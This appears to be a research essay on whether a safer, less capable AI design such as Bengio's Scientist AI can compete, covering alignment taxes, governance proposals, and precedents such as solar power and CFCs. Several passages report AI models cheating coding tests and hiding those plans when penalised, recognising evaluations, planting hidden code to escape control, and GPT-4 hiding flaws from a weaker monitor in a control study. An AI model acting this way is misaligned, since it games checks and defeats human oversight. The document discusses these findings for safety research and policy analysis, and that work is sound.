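Pressure to improve a score can also hide faults. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks. It learned to cheat the tests and wrote out its plans to do so in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and went on cheating. Bengio believes that the most advanced models already recognise tests and behave differently in them. If so, some of the improvement in audit scores may come from models getting better at passing audits without becoming safer.

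### Buyers who pay for assurance

Wiblin asked Bengio whether a safer but less capable system could find buyers in fields such as banking and the military, where a single bad action can be disastrous. Bengio thought early versions of Scientist AI would probably be used in those fields first, because demand for reliability is greatest there and lower capability would hurt sales least. However, LawZero had no product to deploy in either field.

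A hypothetical power company shows how much performance a buyer might give up for safety. A conventional agent would save the company $10 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion blackout. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so the company is better off without the agent. A safer system would save $6 million a year, 40% less, but has only a 0.1% chance each year of causing the same blackout. Its expected damage is $1 million a year, so the company can expect to gain $5 million a year by using it.

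That result depends on who pays for the blackout. If the company bears only a tenth of the damage, the conventional agent is worth $8 million a year to it and the safer one $5.9 million, so it buys the conventional agent. Dangerous work creates a niche for the safer design only if the buyer bears most of the cost of failure or a regulator makes it act as if it did.

Some technologies have spread from such niches to the wider market. In 1962, military and space programmes, which needed small, light and reliable electronics, bought practically all the integrated circuits made in the United States. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to just over $2, and most sales were to other customers. Solar cells powered satellites from 1958, and later navigation buoys and offshore platforms, where running a cable would have cost far more. Those niches kept the technology in production,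 but solar power didn't reach electricity grids on a large scale until governments subsidised it.

Other safer technologies mostly stayed in their niches. The US Department of Defense sponsored the programming language Ada in the 1970s, partly to make software more reliable. Engineers still use it in aircraft and railway signalling, but most other industries preferred languages such as C. In a US military research programme, engineers installed the formally verified kernel seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and security experts who started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer couldn't reach the flight controls. But most phones, laptops and servers still run unverified kernels.

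Integrated circuits became cheap because manufacturers learned to make them in huge numbers, and those lessons applied to circuits for every customer. A proof that an AI won't overload a power line does little for an office assistant, because nobody can write the assistant's safety requirements as a formula. Scientist AI looks better suited to expansion. Bengio says it doesn't need a formula for harm, because the Predictor answers questions about harm in ordinary language and gives less confident answers when a question has several meanings. If the design works at all, a version for banks could therefore share much with one for offices.

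Since August 2025, Amazon's cloud business has sold an AI assurance product called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a customer's written rules into formal logic and tests whether a language model's answers follow from them. Amazon claims accuracy of up to 99% and suggests that power companies could use it when responding to outages. A conventional model still writes the answers, so the product is better evidence of demand for tools that check AI answers than of a niche for a new paradigm.

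### Alignment research inside a laboratory

A laboratory doesn't have to sell the AI system it uses for its own research. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a safer system could therefore be worth using for alignment research even if it were far more expensive to run than its rivals. He thinks a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable.

In his example, the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development cost if an ordinary system did it. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount:

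1% + 10 × 1% = 11%

A company could afford this if it took the danger seriously. With a tax of 100 times, the same calculation gives 101%, which would roughly double the cost of the new model. The higher tax is tolerable in this example only if the untaxed work costs much less. If that work cost 0.1% as much as the new model, the total would be about 10%.

Leike adds the condition that the tax must not rise much with each new generation of models. An aligned model may do the alignment research for its successor, and any capability it has lost makes that research more expensive. Suppose the safer system costs 11 times as much to run as an unaligned one in the first generation, and this multiple doubles each generation. If the research without the tax would still cost 1% of what it costs to develop the model, the taxed cost rises from 11% of development cost in the first generation to 22%,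 44% and then 88% in the fourth.

Leike also considers research that has to succeed only once, because it finds a method that works for every later system. People would need to raise enough money for the whole project before it is too late. If ordinary systems could do the research for $20 million, a tax of 100 times that cost would raise the bill to about $2 billion, which the industry could easily pay. If they needed $1 billion, the bill would be about $101 billion. Leike says the tax matters little unless the untaxed cost is very close to the money available, but with a tax this high, even a project with an untaxed cost of 1% of that money would be slightly too expensive.

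Delay is harder to tolerate. If alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, Leike writes, AI developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very difficult to coordinate. Some performance taxes cause more delay than others. A system that tries ten approaches at once uses ten times the computing power but can finish on the same day, while one that thinks ten times as long about every step takes ten months to finish a one-month project.

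Extra computation also can't make a system do research that is beyond its abilities. Leike might accept the lowest estimate of the extra computation that Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need, but those models are far too small to do alignment research. Under this strategy, the safer design therefore doesn't have to match its competitors, but it must be capable enough to do useful alignment research. If only systems near the frontier are that capable, the promoter still has to do frontier work.

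Bengio gives a strong reason to accept a large performance penalty for safety when AI designs its own successors. Companies plan to let AI do this work, and people may be unable to read all of the resulting code. A deceptive system could hide something in that code to help later versions escape human control, so Bengio considers it reckless to give the job to a system nobody trusts. An honest but slower system would be very valuable for this work, even if no customer would buy it.

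Companies may not put the extra resources into safety even when they have them. Alignment research doesn't have to win customers, but it still competes with a company's products for computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to an alignment effort led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

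### A small proof and a larger sponsor

LawZero plans to test Scientist AI in small models, so it is not working at the frontier for now. It already has sponsors for the early stages. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany has pledged €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main parts of the system at scale.

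A full-scale model needs a bigger sponsor, and Wiblin suggested a company that is behind under the current paradigm, since it has less to lose by switching than the leaders do. If such a company had a 2% chance of leading in two years with the current approach and a 5% chance with a new one, it would have a reason to switch, although it would most likely fail either way. Bengio called the idea plausible, but neither he nor Wiblin named a candidate.

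Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments, because he also worries about one company or country controlling very powerful AI. Wiblin thought countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia would find it very hard to beat the leading companies with the approach those companies already use, but might have a chance with a paradigm the companies weren't pursuing.

TRT World reported that Bengio wants either kind of sponsor to train the system at the same scale as the leading ones, so both would be doing frontier work. Premise 3 then applies to whichever organisation trains the model, and the world faces the same spillover.

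Starting small lets a sponsor learn whether the design works before taking most of the risk. Suppose a full-scale project adds 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk through acceleration, and the design has a 30% chance of working and removing 5 points, but otherwise removes none. Going straight to full scale then increases risk by 0.5 points on average, because it adds 2 points and removes an expected 1.5. Now suppose a small trial adds 0.1 points and reliably shows whether the design works. If the sponsor goes ahead only when it works, the expected reduction in risk is 0.3 × (5 − 2) − 0.1 = 0.8 points.

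The benefit shrinks quickly if the trial is unreliable. If half of the designs that don't work still pass, the expected reduction falls to 0.1 points. This is a serious worry because results from small models can be misleading. The earlier latent-reasoning method, for example, fell behind only at larger sizes.

The promoter also loses control over the decision to stop. LawZero wants safer AI, but its sponsors have other aims too. LawZero's (2026) press release about the government funding quotes Canada's AI minister praising the project for strengthening "sovereign AI capacity" and the industry minister mentioning jobs and competitiveness. A sponsor with those aims might continue after a disappointing safety result if the system was good at science. It might also keep the capability gain and relax the rules that made the design safe.

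### Greenblatt's objection and the case for a portfolio

Greenblatt didn't say in the April 2025 thread which hopes he considered more achievable than steering, but his own research suggests one. In 2023 he, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested ways to get useful work from a powerful model that might be trying to cause harm. GPT-4 wrote programs and tried to hide flaws in some of them. The weaker but more trustworthy GPT-3.5 looked for suspicious programs or edited them, and people could inspect only a few. These arrangements did substantially better than simple alternatives.

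That is the add-on strategy without a new paradigm. Today's models can also reason in readable text and do alignment research inside a laboratory. When these strategies work, they often support Greenblatt, because a developer can get some of the benefit without building a different design. A new paradigm has to offer something that conventional models can't, such as a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's or a researcher with no hidden goals.

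Wiblin used numbers to make the case for improving current systems. If the present course has a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing the worst problems cuts that to 10%, the fixes remove 40 percentage points of risk. A nearly perfect alternative could then remove only the last 10, so it would be worth a quarter as much. Bengio replied that the approaches aren't mutually exclusive. Given the stakes and the uncertainty, he thought it would be foolish to put all the money into one of them, especially when an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend.

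Wiblin's comparison assumes that the fixes work. Suppose instead that they have a 70% chance of reducing the risk to 10% and a 30% chance of leaving it at 50%. They would still reduce the risk by 28 percentage points on average. Suppose also that a safer paradigm would bring the risk down to 5%, but has only a 10% chance of replacing today's paradigm, whether or not the fixes work. Adding it would reduce the risk by another 1.7 points on average, not counting any risk added by developing it. Almost four-fifths of that benefit comes from the cases in which the fixes fail.

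On these figures, Greenblatt is right about where most of the effort should go. Bengio's case for a portfolio is also sound, because 1.7 points is a large reduction for a small share of the money. That case is weaker if the alternative is likely to fail for the same reasons as the fixes. For instance, if the alternative is a fine-tuned conventional model, it might have learned to deceive its testers before the fine-tuning began.

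An unfinished alternative may also be useful. Nesov suggested in the April 2025 thread that even a research programme decades from practical use could guide future AIs doing research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to study. Another participant objected that having some ideas for an AI to elaborate is very different from having an alternative almost ready to use. Nesov answered that if powerful AI is only two years away, even an almost-ready idea would need a lot of help from AI before it could replace today's models. The safer paradigm would then depend on help from the systems it is meant to replace, and its promoters would have to decide how far to trust them.

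## Changing the rules so that a less capable design can win

Governments can also change the competition a safer design faces. They already ban, tax and subsidise products for safety reasons. If they did the same for AI, a safer design might displace more capable rivals.

### What each tool changes

In the invented example, Almanac completes nine fewer jobs in a hundred than Courier, and half of Courier's customers would accept a deficit of five. Suppose also that customers would put up with one more failed job in a hundred to save ten cents a job. Under the earlier choice model, each tool then has this effect:

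| Tool | What it does | Almanac's deficit | Tolerated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9 points | 5 points |
| Safety standard | Limits Courier to the 84 jobs in 100 it can do safely | 3 points | 5 points |
| Fee or liability | Adds 40 cents a job to Courier's price | 9 points | 9 points |
| Subsidy | Takes 40 cents a job off Almanac's price | 9 points | 9 points |
| Procurement | Makes public bodies buy Almanac | 9 points | 5 points for private buyers |
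| Ban | Removes Courier | None against Courier | Depends on the next-best option |

A fee and a subsidy of the same size raise the margin equally, but the fee drives some customers away from AI altogether, while the subsidy brings customers and money into the industry. Anyone who accepts premise 4 therefore has a reason to prefer the fee, especially since subsidies for computing can also make a race more dangerous.

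Liability works like a fee when developers have to pay for harm to outsiders. If Courier did $400 of damage to other people once every 1,000 jobs, its maker would need an extra 40 cents per job to cover the claims. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio suggested that liability might make investment in a safer design profitable even in the short term.

Legal liability works worst against the largest disasters. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to count more than a tenth of the harm. Nobody can sue after human extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers would pay for some of the risk before the worst happened.

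Government procurement gives the safer design early sales and experience, much as the US Navy's submarines did for light-water reactors, but it doesn't change what private buyers will accept.

If Courier were banned, customers would compare Almanac with an older system or with doing the work themselves, and it might do well against either. But the ban would have to cover every system like Courier, including foreign ones that customers could reach over the internet.

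### The MAGIC consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international treaty that would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is well below outside estimates of what was used to train GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before.

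Researchers inside the consortium would first try to build a provably safe system as capable as existing models. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept most of the competitiveness trap argument and write that safer approaches carry a "safety tax". A system with internet access and more computing power is more capable and easier to sell, so competition favours unsafe systems.

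They give two examples of safer designs. Cognitive emulation imitates human reasoning so that a system's limits are predictable, and the Open Agency model separates a system's knowledge of the world from its planning and actions. They concede that neither could compete with a conventional model that kept getting more computing power, so they propose outlawing such models. Miotti worked at Conjecture, the company developing cognitive emulation, so he had an interest in rules that would protect it.

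They also foresee capability spillover. MAGIC's researchers might find a technique for getting the same capability from a much smaller conventional model, which would be easier to constrain. But anyone who applied that technique to the largest existing models could make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers in member countries.

A limit on computation also favours whichever paradigm gets the most capability from each operation, which is often today's. They don't discuss this drawback. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as comparable dense ones. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, the best such model would match a dense model trained with at most 10^22. The limit would apply to a university working on an inefficient, safer design, though MAGIC's own researchers would be exempt.

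Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures, and they leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

### Bengio's coalition of governments

Bengio expects a safer design to match its rivals, so the coalition of governments he prefers wouldn't have to ban those rivals. Its members would fund the most advanced AI together, and Canada and Germany's support for LawZero is a small step toward that. Companies could take part, but the governments would make the decisions. A treaty with verification would stop members from racing one another. The coalition would ideally begin with democracies and eventually include every country.

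Until the major powers joined, this coalition would be less of an escape from the competitiveness trap than MAGIC. A treaty among Canada, Germany and Britain wouldn't restrain the American and Chinese companies at the frontier, so the coalition would have to compete with them.

However, Bengio also suggests a way for a safer design to matter without winning the race. Many governments avoid strict rules because they fear falling behind economically. If a competitive and safe system existed, governments could more easily require every developer to convince independent scientists that its system is safe. The design would only have to show that a country could adopt strict rules without falling behind.

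Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could use their AI to oppress the rest of the world, or that one member could seize control of it. He added that companies at least have no armies. Bengio replied that the members would need a clear contract about their mission, and that a group can survive one bad member.

Whether a coalition of governments is safer than a single government depends on what one member can do alone. Suppose each of ten governments independently has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical. If misusing the AI takes six of them, the chance that enough turn tyrannical is about 1 in 7,000. If any one of them can copy the system and use it alone, the chance is 65%, far worse than the 10% from trusting a single government.

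### Enforcement, power and the states outside

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the general case for holding back AI capabilities in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, favours preparing to slow AI down but takes the objections seriously.

Carlsmith thinks an AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is a common comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, which he sees as a reason for optimism.

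In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, your country has good reason to race. If the rival is waiting, racing gives your country a 50% chance of surviving in a world it leads, while waiting gives it a 90% chance of surviving in a shared one. Waiting is better if the shared world is worth at least 56% as much to your country as the one it would lead. A treaty would then mainly have to reassure each side that the other was waiting. It would fail if one side didn't believe in the danger.

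Enforcement gets harder with time because governments can track chips and data centres but can't easily track better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI did the research.

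MAGIC would respond by lowering its limit over time. Carlsmith guesses a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. A safer design might be ready within a few years if it is close to today's methods, but probably not if it needs entirely new mathematical foundations.

Someone would have to approve the safer design once it was ready. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about approval within one country, because a regulator can inspect a company's secrets without building AI itself, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. Between countries, there may be no inspector that everyone trusts. If the United States showed anything to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect China to find out.

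Rivals could avoid this problem by sharing all their research or merging their projects. Alternatively, one dominant country could enforce the rules on the others. But merging projects or letting one country dominate would concentrate power, and stopping secret research on algorithms could require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

A democracy that restrained only its own companies could also lose its lead to an authoritarian rival. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this risk, since such a rival might use AI to dominate permanently. MAGIC would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join.

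That may not be enough. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, this ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips.

Carlsmith also points out that governments could use restraint to steer AI development, by allowing narrow or less agentic systems while holding back the most dangerous kind. This would directly favour designs like Scientist AI. He expects the lost usefulness to be a bigger problem than supporters of this idea hope.

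### The rules so far

By early December 2026, no government had adopted anything close to MAGIC. Most attention had gone to milder proposals from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September that would give safety work time to keep up without halting training:

- every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
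- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

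The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but he didn't want the industry to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In his view, regulation matters because it changes which uses of a technology make money.

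On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. As the Associated Press reported, the accord relies on companies to police themselves and has no legal force.

Binding rules exist elsewhere. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and restrict or withdraw a model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers.

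At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation and conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is close to premise 4. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation, but he proposed no figures. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm.

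Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* also reports that six researchers from the evaluation organisation METR have had employee-like access since mid-October.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that the dangerous point is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Even the proposed legal minimum would add only 12 to 18 months, which is little time to develop a new paradigm. Investors didn't seem to expect much harm to the business. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

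Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar described the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the law used that test, a powerful but controllable design might remain legal. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes some AI law more likely, although Trump could veto it.

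None of these measures favours one paradigm over another. The EU's rules and Amodei's proposals would set duties for all frontier developers, whatever they build. Amodei wants extra time mainly to study and improve current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, giving the current paradigm more time may not be enough. Some public money does favour a particular paradigm, but it is for research, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the grants to LawZero.

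A neutral rule can favour one design if only that design can meet it. In the 1970s, American limits on exhaust pollution led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. A threshold like Amodei's could have a similar effect if regulators demanded evidence of safety that conventional models couldn't provide. If regulators accepted a good score on a standard audit, conventional developers would pass too, and the rule would give the safer design no advantage.

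### Solar power

In the April 2025 thread, Gietelink Oldenziel called solar power the best available example of steering, because people had developed it partly for environmental reasons and it had become fairly competitive. But he said it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. He also thought nobody had shown that subsidies made it cheap, and guessed that they had mattered little compared with ordinary technical and economic progress.

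Habryka replied that the strategy had worked quite well, since renewable sources already supplied about 40% of the European Union's energy. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the figure covered only one region and only electricity, which is just part of energy use. Another participant said that steering could work, but that the same effort would achieve more if spent on safeguards, bans or reducing the harm directly.

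Solar power's current share of energy supports Gietelink Oldenziel's side of the argument. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and, according to the research group Ember, 8.8% in the first half of 2025. Their share of all energy in 2024 was between about 1% and 3%, depending on how statisticians treat the heat that power stations waste. Solar power is growing very fast, but it hasn't yet displaced its rivals, and the world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than ever before.

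He was probably wrong about subsidies. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, the total must double a little over six times, to about 74 times its starting level, for the price to fall by three-quarters. Germany helped create demand for those panels by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity from 2000.

The pattern alone doesn't show that subsidies made panels cheaper, because people also buy more panels when the price falls. In 2006, Gregory Nemet found that accumulated experience explained little of the earlier fall in cost. Larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon explained more. But companies build larger factories when they expect more customers, so policy may still have played an important role.

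Later studies tried to separate the causes. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Todd Gerarden (2023) modelled panel manufacturers' decisions and estimated that subsidies to buyers raised worldwide adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, before counting the subsidies' effect on innovation. Counting that effect increased the environmental benefits by at least another 22%. Some of the gain went to countries that paid nothing, because manufacturers sold their cheaper panels everywhere.

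So governments can make a cleaner technology competitive sooner than the market would have. But it took a long time. Large-scale public support began after the 1973 oil crisis, and half a century later the technology still supplies a small part of the world's energy.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Hausenloy and colleagues prefer the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. This 1987 treaty covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most importantly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

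The treaty and the substitutes for CFCs depended on each other. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but gave up around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely. The candidates cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them. DuPont resumed the work in 1986, as a treaty became more likely.

The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but that was enough to guarantee a market for substitutes. As companies developed them, governments became willing to go further. In 1990 they agreed to end production almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Bengio hopes for the same sequence, in which a workable alternative makes a strict rule easier to adopt.

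The treaty also gave countries reasons to join, and every country eventually did. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, so a country couldn't stay out and keep selling to them. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and a fund paid their extra costs.

Some people cheated, but scientists could detect it by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

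Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water can be detected from a distance, but there is no comparable way to measure AI development. The New Indian Express draws this contrast with the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in those three places but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The article points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

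CFCs also had only a few large producers, which could profit from selling the substitutes. Today's AI companies might likewise profit from a safer design that ran in their existing data centres, but they would have less reason to welcome one that made their chips and expertise worthless.

Both precedents differ from AI in a more basic way. A solar panel that produces twice as much electricity isn't twice as dangerous, and a refrigerator with a safer coolant can work as well as the old one without harming the ozone layer. Their makers could therefore try to match their rivals' performance without adding to the original danger. Developers of a safer AI system compete by making it better at tasks such as planning, writing software and doing research, and those abilities are part of the hazard. If the safety property failed, a subsidy that had made the system competitive would have paid for another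 dangerous system.

If governments capped the capability of conventional AI, a safer design would only have to reach that cap, rather than keep up with systems that continue to improve. This is a reason to rely more on restricting conventional AI than on subsidising the safer design.
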